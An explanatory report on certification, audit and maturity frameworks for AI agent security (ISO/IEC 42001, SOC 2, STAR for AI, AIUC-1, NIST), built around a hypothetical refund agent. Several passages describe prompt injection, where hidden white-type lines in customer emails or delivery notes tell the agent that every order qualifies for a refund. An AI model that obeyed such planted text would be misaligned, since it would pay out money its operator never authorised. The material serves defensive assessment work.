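# Certification and Maturity Models for the Security and Trust of AI Agents

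## What certification, audits and maturity levels mean for an AI agent

Certification is a formal statement by an independent third party that something meets stated requirements. A maturity model is a scale of ordered levels, each with its own requirements. An assessor places an organisation, a deployed system or a software release at one of these levels. Both practices are decades old, and manufacturers, software suppliers and government buyers relied on them long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence. Companies now sell certificates and maturity levels for AI agents, some based on standards written for agents, such as AIUC-1. A buyer who is shown a certificate or level needs to know who the assessor was, what they examined and which requirements applied.

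### What an AI agent is and why its security differs

An AI agent is a system in which a language model acts towards a goal with limited human direction. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a maturity model for released agents, describes a control loop around the language model that plans, calls software tools, reads and writes memory, acts on its surroundings and decides when to stop. Whether the agent worked correctly therefore depends on the whole sequence of steps, and a sensible final answer can hide a bad step.

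An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid, the agent reads the email, looks up the order, decides whether the complaint qualifies, calls the payment tool and sends a reply. It can issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval.

An ordinary refund program could do much of this with a web form. The customer's complaint would be data in a text field, and the software would never treat it as a command unless a programmer had made a mistake. The refund agent lacks this separation because its language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one continuous text. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but training makes this more likely without guaranteeing it. An attacker can therefore add a line in white type at the foot of the email, stating that the refund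 policy changed this morning and every order on the account now qualifies. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. The $200 cap still holds if ordinary code in the payment tool enforces it, but an attacker who finds wording that works can send it fifty times and collect $10,000 in refunds that are each within the cap.

The agent's behaviour also varies between runs. A language model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same email can lead to a refund in one run and a refusal in another. One successful test shows that the agent can behave well, but testers need many runs to estimate how often it does.

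The shop probably rents the agent's model from another company. If that provider updates the model but keeps the same product name, the agent's behaviour shifts even though the shop's own code hasn't changed. Naik and colleagues list such silent changes among the failures that come with agents, along with runs that never end, irreversible actions in the outside world and false entries planted in an agent's memory.

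Older security practice is still useful. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports widespread agreement among those who replied that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. That seems about right for the refund agent. Limiting what the payment tool can do is routine engineering, but there is no routine way to decide how much testing is enough to show that an email cannot trick the agent into issuing a refund.

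### The parts of a conformity assessment

The common vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a note adds that the process can also show that they are not fulfilled. Any assessment needs an object, requirements, evidence, an assessor and a decision.

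The object of an assessment is whatever the requirements apply to. The standard's examples include products, processes, services, systems, persons, organisations and claims. An assessor hired to assess "the refund agent" might examine the shop's procedures for running it, one release of the software, or the claim that no refund exceeds $200.

A requirement is a stated need or expectation, and it can be detailed or general. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), uses a water pipe as an example. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer, whereas a design standard specifies copper of a given gauge and diameter. For the refund agent, "no email causes a refund that the order records do not support" is a performance requirement, and "a filter scans incoming email for hidden instructions" is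 a design requirement. The design requirement is far easier to check, but attacks can get past a filter that is present and working. The primer also warns against requirements that miss their purpose. For example, a standard that covers the cord of a coffee pot but ignores the heating element gives no confidence in the pot's electrical safety.

Evidence comes from testing, inspection or audit. Testing follows a procedure to determine characteristics of the object. Inspection examines the object and compares it with the requirements, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. An audit collects relevant information, such as records and statements of fact, and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements that the parties set beforehand. For the shop, a tester sends hostile emails, an inspector reads the payment tool's settings, and an auditor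 asks for the log of who approved the last model change.

ISO/IEC 17000 sorts assessors by their relation to the object.

| Party | Relation to the object | Example for the refund agent | Name of the resulting statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Provides the object, or is the object | The shop's own security team | Declaration |
| Second | Has a user's interest in the object | A payment company deciding whether to let the agent move money | No special term |
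| Third | Is independent of the provider and has no user's interest | An outside certification body | Certification |

A consultant who acts on the shop's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party, however well known the consultant's firm. Being paid by the shop does not by itself make an assessor a first party, since the shop also pays its certifier. The standard defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority. It requires independence from the provider of the object being assessed, but not from whoever wrote the rules. The certification body can itself own the rules, which the standard calls a scheme. A company may therefore write requirements for agents, assess agents against them, issue the certificates and still qualify as a third party.

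The decision is a separate step from gathering evidence. Someone reviews whether the evidence was suitable and adequate, then decides whether it shows that the requirements are met. Attestation follows only if the decision is positive, and in this vocabulary it means issuing a statement to that effect. The statement conveys assurance but is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. Accountants use "attestation" more narrowly. An attestation report, such as a SOC 2 report, is an accountant's signed opinion on a company's controls, not a certificate.

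Surveillance systematically repeats assessment activities to keep a statement of conformity valid. The body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it when the object no longer meets the requirements. Surveillance matters much more for an agent whose provider can quickly replace the model than for most products, which change slowly enough for occasional checks.

Accreditation is a third-party statement that an assessor, such as a certifier, is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out *specific* activities. Accreditation for food safety, for example, does not show that a certifier can assess AI agents. The definition of certification does not require accreditation, and IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* presents it as an option for certifiers who want to give further confidence. (IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, was the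 worldwide association of accreditation bodies; according to ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification*, it merged in 2026 into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.) Sales pages do not always make clear whether a certification comes from an accredited body.

### A certified company, a certified product and a tested sample

Different standards govern assessors according to what they assess, and a certificate for one object is easy to mistake for a certificate for another.

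A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation handles a subject such as quality or information security. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), numbered ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the rules for bodies that certify such systems. According to BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems*, certification demonstrates that the system conforms to the specified requirements, can consistently achieve the policy and objectives the organisation has set for itself, and is effectively implemented. If the shop's management system for AI were certified, a buyer could reasonably expect that somebody is responsible for the refund agent and that the shop assesses risks and follows up incidents, but would still not know how the agent responds to a hostile email.

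IAF and ISO state that certification to ISO 9001, the quality management standard, does not imply that the product is certified. Their *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* repeats the point for food safety and adds that a certified company may still have to recall products. European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017) rules out the certification mark on packaging in direct contact with the product, and requires any printed statement to refer to the management system, not the product. By the same logic, the shop could write in the footer of the agent's emails that the shop's management system is certified, but not that the agent is certified.

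To certify the agent itself, an assessor would work under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2012), numbered ISO/IEC 17065, which covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. Certification under this standard is meant to give confidence that the product fulfils specified requirements. Its scope has to identify the product, the scheme, and the standards with their publication dates. Some schemes begin with tests and an assessment of the supplier's quality system, then keep sampling from production and from the open market. Others consist of type testing alone, in which a laboratory tests a specimen of the design and the result stands for all the copies. Type testing suits products such as kettles, whose copies are nearly identical. For the refund agent, the result would stand only for the configuration tested, and the next model update could make the agent behave differently.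 DIN's *Conformity assessment* (2026) contains the final draft of a new edition, on which DIN, the German standards institute, invited comments until 28 October 2026.

Laboratories work under a third set of rules, ISO/IEC 17025, which sets requirements for their competence, impartiality and consistent operation (ISO/IEC, 2017). A laboratory may claim conformity only for the range of activities it has defined, so a good record in electrical safety tests does not carry over to testing for prompt injection. The customer gets a test result. According to Carnahan and Phelps, testing does not include an attestation, although a certifier can base one on the result.

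The laboratory standard also covers decision rules, which describe how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it states that something conforms. The choice of rule matters a great deal for systems that vary between runs. Suppose the requirement is that fewer than 1 in 100 hostile emails succeed against the refund agent, and the laboratory sends 100 of them and none succeeds. A simple rule would pass the agent on that result, but an agent that fails 1 time in 100 would also pass this test about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A stricter rule might require enough emails without a failure that such an agent would pass less than 5% of the time, which takes about 300 emails. A laboratory using either rule could honestly report that the agent met the requirement. Even the stricter rule assumes that the test emails resemble what attackers will send later, and attackers have a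 strong incentive to send something different.

### Where maturity levels come from

Software maturity models grew out of the US Department of Defense's need, in the late 1980s, to judge which contractors could be relied on to deliver software. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed what became the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). It placed a software organisation on one of five levels, from "initial", where success depended on individual effort, to "optimizing", where the organisation measured its own processes and kept improving them. Its successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), kept five levels and also covered other kinds of engineering work.

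Naik and colleagues describe CMMI as a staged model, which fixes the practices required at each level. An organisation cannot reach a level if it neglects one of the required practices, however well it performs the others. Other models let each capability advance through its own steps, so the result is a profile rather than a single number. The international standard ISO/IEC 33020 rates each process separately on six levels, from "incomplete" to "innovating".

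A pass-or-fail result shows whether the assessor found one set of requirements to be met. A level shows the highest set that the assessor found to be met, so even an organisation near the bottom of the scale can advertise a level. The numbers only rank the levels. The step from 1 to 2 may be far smaller than the step from 2 to 3, because the model's designers chose the thresholds. A level also doesn't show who assigned it. The shop could quickly rate itself at level 4, while an accredited certifier could confirm level 2 after weeks of work. A buyer could turn either level into a pass by accepting only suppliers at level 2 or above.

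CMM and CMMI rate organisations, on the theory that good processes tend to yield good software. Like a management-system certificate, a high rating doesn't show that a particular agent is secure. The shop can have mature procedures and still run a refund agent that follows the instruction in white type.

### Keeping the claim apart from the check

A single maturity level cannot show both how much is claimed about an agent's security and how strong the evidence is. Two shops could each announce that their refund agent is at "level 3". One has shown only that its payment tool refuses anything over $200, and an outside laboratory spent a month trying to break that limit. The other claims that its agent resists prompt injection, but its evidence is a design document.

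The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products that long predates AI agents, separate the security functions a product claims from the rigour of the evaluation, which is graded on seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Naik and colleagues point out that these levels rise independently of the functions claimed, and cite them as a precedent for separating a rating from its evidence. A high EAL therefore means that evaluators rigorously examined whatever the supplier claimed, which may be very little, so a buyer has to read the claim as well as the level.

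Machine learning has a smaller precedent in the ML Test Score, a checklist of 28 tests of whether a system is ready for production. As Naik and colleagues describe it, a test run by hand earns half a point and an automated one earns a full point, so stronger evidence raises the score. The final score is the lowest of four section scores, so a team can't make up for a neglected area with a strong one. But the score mixes the evidence with the result. Two tests run by hand earn the same one point as a single automated test, and the total doesn't show which of these a team did. For the refund agent, the Common Criteria's arrangement is more informative because a buyer would see the shop's claim about hostile emails and, separately, the level of evidence behind it.

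### What has to be settled for agents

Current frameworks can support certification of an agent, rather than of the company that runs it, only if their requirements are precise enough for an outsider to check and their scope names the model, the tools and the data.

A maturity level depends on how assessors assign it. If two assessors would assign different levels from the same evidence, the difference between level 2 and level 3 may reflect the assessor more than the agent.

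Before certifying the refund agent, a certifier would need technical standards that provide at least an agreed way to test for prompt injection, a rule for deciding whether the agent passes when results vary between runs, and a reliable way to tell whether the model answering email today is the one the laboratory tested.

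## Which frameworks an agent can be certified against

Many frameworks describe how to secure or govern AI, but only a few lead to a certificate or an auditor's report. The others are advice, and a company that claims to be "aligned" with one has usually judged itself. To support certification, a framework has to settle six things:

1. what the assessor examines, such as one release of the refund agent or the shop's procedures for running it
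2. requirements that an outsider can check ("the payment tool refuses anything over $200", as opposed to "the agent is robust")
3. how the assessor gathers evidence, including which records to read or how many hostile emails to send
4. which results count as a pass
5. what assessors must know, and how anyone confirms that they know it
6. who signs the decision and answers for it if it turns out to be wrong

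A framework can meet all six conditions and still be of little use to a particular buyer, because it covers something other than what that buyer cares about. For example, another retailer might want to buy the refund agent from the shop that built it. This buyer mostly wants to know how often an email with hidden instructions leads to a refund, and whether the model in the shop's demonstration is the one that will answer customers next month. A supplier can show buyers the results of an ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 or STAR for AI assessment, but none of these frameworks requires an outside assessor to measure how often such attacks succeed.

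### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for the management system of an organisation that provides, develops or uses AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets the rules for certifiers.

The audit is based on a statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving others out. Auditors read risk assessments and records, interview staff and look for evidence that the company does what its documents describe. The certifier must confirm that serious failures have been corrected before it grants the certificate, but it can accept a plan for fixing minor ones. The certificate must identify the version of the statement it is based on. The buyer should ask for that statement, since two certified companies may have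 adopted quite different controls.

For the refund agent, an auditor would expect the shop's risk assessment to cover prompt injection and would check who is responsible for dealing with it. Suppose the shop sent its agent 100 hostile emails, three of them led to refunds, and a manager accepted the risk because the cap limits each loss to $200. The shop could still conform if the manager had the authority to accept the risk and followed the shop's own criteria. A company with a stricter policy might withdraw the same agent, and it would also conform. The certificate does not show how often attacks succeed, because the auditor judges how the shop handles the risk.

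ISO/IEC 42006 sets fairly demanding requirements for auditors. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training that includes auditing. They also need recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management system audits. The team as a whole must know about machine learning, impact assessment, bias and data quality, among other subjects, but isn't required to be skilled in attacking language models. Team leaders need experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 they can substitute three audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Some current team leaders may therefore have learned to audit on systems that don't use AI.

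To stay impartial, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits under another name. Certifiers can seek accreditation themselves, and accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria.

Certifiers must hold insurance or an equivalent, with cover proportional to their clients' turnover. A note in the standard limits this requirement to damage from breaches of organisational obligations and excludes product liability. If an attacker steals $10,000 through the refund agent, the certifier's insurer probably wouldn't compensate the buyer.

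Every management system certificate must also state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. A product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, can reuse the management system certificate to avoid a second audit of the same procedures. The scheme would still need its own requirements and tests for the agent.

### SOC 2

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US professional body for certified public accountants. A company describes its own system and chooses its controls, and an accountant gives an opinion on whether those controls meet the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

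A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers one software platform at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as of 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. The Type 2 report on OneMeta, a software company, covers 1 August to 31 October 2024 and includes criteria for the security category. It lists exceptions, where the auditor found that a control had not worked as described, and management's responses.

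In a SOC 2 report, the accountant gives a favourable opinion if the controls meet the criteria in all material respects. A report with a favourable opinion can still list exceptions, so the buyer should read the test results as well as the opinion.

The buyer of the refund agent could learn more from a Type 2 report than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the shop names the $200 cap as a control, the accountant tests whether the payment tool enforced it during the period. If the control is that an engineer approves every model change, the accountant checks a sample of changes for approvals. But if the model's provider replaces the model without telling the shop, the shop has no record of the change, so the accountant can't include it in the sample.

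The shop's report usually doesn't cover the provider's controls, so the buyer would have to ask for a separate report on the provider. Even that might reveal little about the model, because AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software, as Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* notes.

A buyer of the refund agent should want both the security and processing integrity categories covered. A report on security alone would cover who can log in to the payment system, but might not cover whether the agent pays the right refunds. That falls under processing integrity, which covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised.

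The AICPA's current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, with supporting guidance revised in 2022, and contain nothing specific to AI. An accountant can still apply them to an agent. If the agent's controls included a filter for hostile emails, the accountant would check that the filter was running, but not whether attackers could get past it. *AI Accuracy*, from the US accounting firm Sensiba, similarly notes that SOC reports focus on IT controls and are not designed to validate an AI system's accuracy.

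Sensiba offers a different kind of accountant's report, based on agreed-upon procedures. The parties agree on what the accountant will do, and the accountant reports the findings without giving an opinion. Sensiba has an interest in selling these reports, but the format could suit the refund agent well. The shop and the buyer could agree that the accountant's team will send 300 hostile emails to a named version of the agent and report how many led to refunds. The buyer would then have to decide whether that number was low enough.

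### The proposed revision of the SOC 2 criteria

The AICPA has proposed changes that would bring AI into SOC 2. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft adds points of focus on prompt manipulation, model monitoring, data poisoning, training data and automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the revision, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, but companies may adopt it earlier.

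Points of focus illustrate what a company might consider in meeting a criterion, and its controls need not address every one. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, an accounting firm's summary of the AICPA's existing guidance, explains that the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. If the AICPA keeps this approach, the shop could receive a favourable report under the new criteria without a specific control against prompt injection. The revision would still make the omission harder to overlook, because it would list prompt manipulation and the auditor would have to consider whether the shop met the criterion without a specific control against it.

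The AICPA is also consulting on the criteria for describing a system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). For a buyer of agents, the description may matter as much as the controls. If the shop's description covers its "customer service platform" but doesn't mention a language model, the buyer can't tell whether the accountant examined the refund agent.

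### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit, contains 243 control objectives in 18 security domains, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI*. The matrix comes with auditing guidelines, mappings to other standards and a questionnaire called the AI-CAIQ. Its accompanying assurance programme, STAR for AI, extends the CSA's older Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk programme for cloud services.

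At Level 1 of STAR for AI, a company assesses itself. Level 2 requires a third-party ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a "Valid-AI-ted" questionnaire, in which the CSA's software has scored the company's answers. Neither is an independent check of all 243 objectives, because the ISO auditor works from the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 and the company answers the questionnaire itself. The scoring software can catch a vague or missing answer, but it can't test the refund agent by sending it an email.

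The buyer of the refund agent would therefore learn roughly the same things from Level 2 as from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and would also get a detailed set of written claims. The buyer can use those claims to compare suppliers question by question, and can put them into a contract so that a false claim has consequences.

The CSA also runs a public registry of suppliers, which accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In June 2026 it announced that companies already in the registry could add a trustmark for AIUC-1, a standard for agents that calls for adversarial testing every quarter (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The mark appears on the company's listing, but a supplier with several agents might have certified only one, so the buyer should ask for the certificate and check that it names the refund agent.

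Nobody can yet certify against the CSA's newest addition to STAR for AI, an annex on catastrophic risk. The annex deals with loss of human oversight, uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems and irreversible harm to society at large. Campus Technology gives the timetable for its four phases:

- June to September 2026: turn the scenarios into controls that an auditor can check.
- October to December 2026: develop protocols for validating them.
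- January to June 2027: run pilot assessments and train assessors.
- July to December 2027: publish the first entries in the registry.

This order is sensible and shows how much work it takes to get from a list of risks to a certificate. The annex has little to do with refunds, although a human oversight control could reasonably apply to any agent that moves money.

Another recent CSA project is closer to what the buyer of the refund agent needs. In April 2026 the CSA announced it had taken over Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), an open specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. A conforming system intercepts each action, compares it with a policy, ties it to an identity and keeps a tamper-evident record. A tester could ask the refund agent for a $250 refund and see whether the system stopped it and recorded the attempt. To turn the specification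 into a certificate, someone would have to decide how many such attempts to make, which failures to tolerate and who is competent to run the test.

### SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint product with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents and is responsible for AIUC-1. The product combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It is in a pilot phase, and the full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

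The partners will probably divide the work according to the existing rules for each half. A licensed accountant has to sign the SOC 2 opinion. The AIUC-1 part needs an auditor accredited for that standard and someone able to attack the agent. One firm can hold both qualifications. Schellman, an accounting firm that issues SOC reports, is also an accredited AIUC-1 auditor, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. This accreditation appears to come from AIUC's own scheme, not from a separate authority such as the US accreditation body ANAB.

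Accountants may not have all the skills this work requires. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a joint report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart that calls the profession ideally positioned to provide assurance on AI. Both bodies represent accountants, so they have an interest in that conclusion. For the refund agent, the attacks are the harder part of the work. Most accounting firms can check who approved a model change, but far fewer employ people who can write an email that deceives a language model.

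The partners describe the product as an "assurance certification", a phrase that combines two different kinds of document. A SOC 2 Type 2 report describes the accountant's tests and their results, and OneMeta's runs to more than 70 pages. A certificate states only that the holder met the requirements. The combined product would be most useful to the buyer of the refund agent if it presented the attack results beside the control test results and included the number of hostile emails, the number that led to refunds and the model version.

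The buyer should also compare the dates of the SOC 2 period, the attack tests and any model change. Suppose the SOC 2 part covers January to June, the testers attacked the agent in March, and the provider replaced the model in April. The accountant's opinion would cover the controls around the agent for all six months, but the attack results would apply to a model that customers stopped using in April.

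### Frameworks that are guidance only

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is probably the best-known document in this group. It is voluntary and arranges its desired outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that an organisation evaluates and documents the security of its AI system. The shop could send the refund agent five hostile emails or 5,000 and report either test as consistent with the framework. The framework is hard to certify against because NIST meant it to suit any organisation. Somebody would first have to decide, for each kind of system, what is being certified, the minimum amount of testing and what counts as a pass.

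NIST's Cyber AI Profile, first released as a draft in December 2025, is narrower. It applies the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first area directly concerns whether the refund agent is safe to buy. A certifier would have to extract that part, turn its outcomes into minimum requirements and define a test for each.

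ISACA's *Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* (2026) deals specifically with agents. It provides a set of controls, a secure-by-default checklist and a guide to classifying and handling data. The checklist is close to something an outsider could check, but certification would also need a rule on which items are compulsory, the evidence required for each, and a body to issue the decision. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, also offers a credential in AI auditing, but it certifies people rather than agents.

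Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people accountable for what it does, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. The shop's $200 cap is one such limit. An assessor could confirm that the cap exists, but would have no basis for deciding whether $200 is low enough, or whether a person should approve the tenth refund to the same customer. A certifiable version would need limits for particular kinds of action, or at least a method for deriving them, as well as rules for assessors.

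### Results of the test

The table applies the six conditions to each framework. AIUC-1 is left out because the answer depends on its detailed requirements.

| Framework | Object | Checkable requirements | Method | Pass rule | Assessors | Who answers | What a supplier can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's AI management system | Yes | Audit | No serious failure left uncorrected | Competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifier | Certificate for the company |
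| SOC 2 | The system the company describes | Yes, through controls the company chooses | Accountant's examination | Criteria met in all material respects | Licensed accountants | Accounting firm | Attestation report |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The supplier's AI controls | Yes | Questionnaire | No independent decision | None | Supplier | Self-assessment |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | The management system and the supplier's answers | Yes | ISO/IEC 42001 audit and automated scoring | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and scored answers | As for ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifier for the audit, supplier for the answers | Certificate and scored self-assessment |
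| CSA annex on catastrophic risk | AI systems in use | In development | In development | In development | Training due in 2027 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation's AI | Mostly too broad | Left to the user | None | None | User | Own claim of alignment |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | An organisation's cybersecurity for AI | Partly | Left to the user | None | None | User | Own claim of alignment |
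| ISACA's recommendations | AI agents | Partly, through the checklist | Left to the user | None | None | User | Own claim of alignment |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that use agents | Partly | Left to the user | None | None | User | Own claim of alignment |

Suppliers often collect several of these documents. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents for audit and advisory work, announced an AIUC-1 certificate in addition to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Together they give a buyer evidence about the company's management, its controls over a period and the agent's behaviour under attack. A STAR for AI Level 2 listing adds only the scored questionnaire to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because both rest on the same audit. If the refund agent had only those two credentials, the buyer would have no outside evidence of how it responds to a customer's email that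 contains a line hidden in white type.

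## Setting the scope and the requirements

Certification announcements can leave it unclear what the assessor examined. In November 2026 BlackLine, which sells accounting software, described itself as the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 certification, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. A platform can contain one or many agents. KPMG announced a certified "AI capability", and in the same announcement a co-founder of AIUC called it KPMG's "own agent" and "an agentic system". These phrases may all be accurate, but a buyer cannot tell from them which model, tools and data the certificate covers.

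Those details belong in the scope statement. The certifier and the company should agree on it before they discuss requirements, because the scope determines which requirements apply. An agent that can't spend money, for example, doesn't need a spending limit.

### Drawing the boundary

In July 2026 AIUC responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Its response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, proposes separate definitions for an AI agent and an agentic system. An agent is software that pursues a goal someone else has set, and that can choose, order and carry out actions with some autonomy. The agentic system is everything through which the agent operates, including its prompts, data, memory, tools, permissions, any other agents and the people who oversee it.

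This difference matters once the shop adds a second model, such as one that summarises long emails before the refund agent reads them. The summariser takes no actions, so it arguably isn't an agent under AIUC's definition, and a certificate for "the refund agent" could leave it out. But if the summariser copies the hidden line about a new refund policy into its summary, the refund agent receives that line in text from the shop's own software. The boundary should therefore enclose the whole agentic system.

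One practical way to find the boundary is to start from the harm, here a refund that the shop should not have paid, and trace back everything that could have contributed to it. This includes the model, which the provider may update without notice, so the scope needs a dated version and a note on whether the provider keeps that version fixed. It also includes the prompt, because an employee can rewrite the agent's instructions in a minute, and a new sentence about being generous to loyal customers could change its decisions as much as a new model would.

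Data flows are easier to overlook. Besides the customer's email, the refund agent reads the order record, which may contain a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout. An attacker can hide an instruction in that note too. UK Government Security's general guidance on scoping systems recommends using architecture diagrams and considering dependencies and exclusions. A diagram of the refund agent would show an arrow from the checkout form to the model, which might prompt someone to ask about the delivery note.

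The deployment setting is also part of the boundary. An agent that resists hostile emails in English may do worse in Polish or on transcripts of phone calls. AIUC would also include the agent's credentials, the points where people approve its actions, limits on money and volume, and the ways to monitor and stop it.

### A weak and a strong scope statement

Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives a sample statement for an invented company. It names the management system, the company's role as an AI provider, its software platform, its headquarters and the dated version of its statement of applicability. That is reasonable for a management system. It contains no model version, tool or data source, so a company that copied its form for an agent's certificate would end up with something like this:

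> The certification covers the shop's AI-powered customer service platform, including automated refunds.

The shop could replace the model, raise the cap to $2,000 and connect a phone line, and this statement would still be accurate. A strong statement would stop being accurate after any of those changes:

| Item | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| Software | Refund agent, release 3.2, and summarising model, release 1.4 |
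| Language model | The provider's version dated 3 August 2026, with automatic updates switched off |
| Prompts | Refund instructions, version 18; summarising instructions, version 5 |
| Tools | Order lookup (read only); email reply; payment tool (up to $200 per refund without approval, no daily limit) |
| Data the models read | Email text, text in attachments, order records including delivery notes |
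| Memory | None kept between emails |
| Identity | The agent's own account in the payment system |
| Other agents | None |
| Human approval | An employee approves every refund above $200 |
| Setting | The shop's own website, emails in English, up to 3,000 a month |
| Exclusions | Phone and chat; the provider's training and hosting of the model; use by any other company |
| Requirements | AIUC-1, release of 15 July 2026 |
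| Changes that reopen the assessment | Any change to the model, prompts, tools, limits, data sources or setting |

A scope statement can be strong even when the agent it describes is weak. This one states that the payment tool has no daily limit, so a careful reader can see that the $200 cap doesn't limit the total loss. The last row doesn't necessarily require repeating the whole assessment after every prompt edit. AIUC generally prefers to reassess only the affected parts, provided the company can demonstrate that the rest is unaffected.

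### Dividing responsibility between provider, builder and customer

The exclusions are a problem for the retailer because the certificate doesn't cover the retailer's own use of the agent. The model provider, the company that built the agent and the retailer would share responsibility for that use.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has written separate auditing guidelines for these roles to go with its AI Controls Matrix. Under the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, auditors examine areas such as training data, dataset contracts and bias safeguards, and review any SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 reports. Under the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, auditors of the company that builds the application confirm that the audit plan covers AI features and third-party dependencies, and check evidence from functional, performance and security tests. The *AICMv1.1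 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* makes the customer responsible for controls within its own organisation.

Responsibility for preventing prompt injection spans all three roles. The provider can train the model to resist hostile instructions, the shop can restrict the payment tool, and the retailer can decide how much money the agent can access. If a hidden instruction leads to a refund, each company can plausibly blame the other two. A contract should therefore assign each requirement to a single company. For instance, the shop might be responsible for making the payment tool refuse anything over the cap, and the retailer for setting the cap.

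Some gaps will remain. For example, the provider may not disclose how often its model follows hidden instructions. AIUC recommends that a financial institution document such gaps and the controls that compensate for them, and the same advice suits a retailer. The retailer could record that it doesn't know how often the model follows hidden instructions and keep the cap low for that reason.

AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a configured deployment is properly controlled, and that a provider-level certificate does not show that a particular use is configured safely. The same is true of the shop's own certificate once the retailer installs the agent. If the retailer connects it to a different payment system and raises the cap to $1,000, the certificate is still useful background, but someone has to check the new configuration.

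### From a threat to something an auditor can check

Once the scope is settled, requirements can come from a list of threats. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The examples below apply this list to the refund agent.

| Code | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
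| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | A hidden line in an email convinces the agent that every order qualifies for a refund |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses the payment tool as permitted, but refunds the same kettle four times |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | A customer uses the agent's wider access to read someone else's order |
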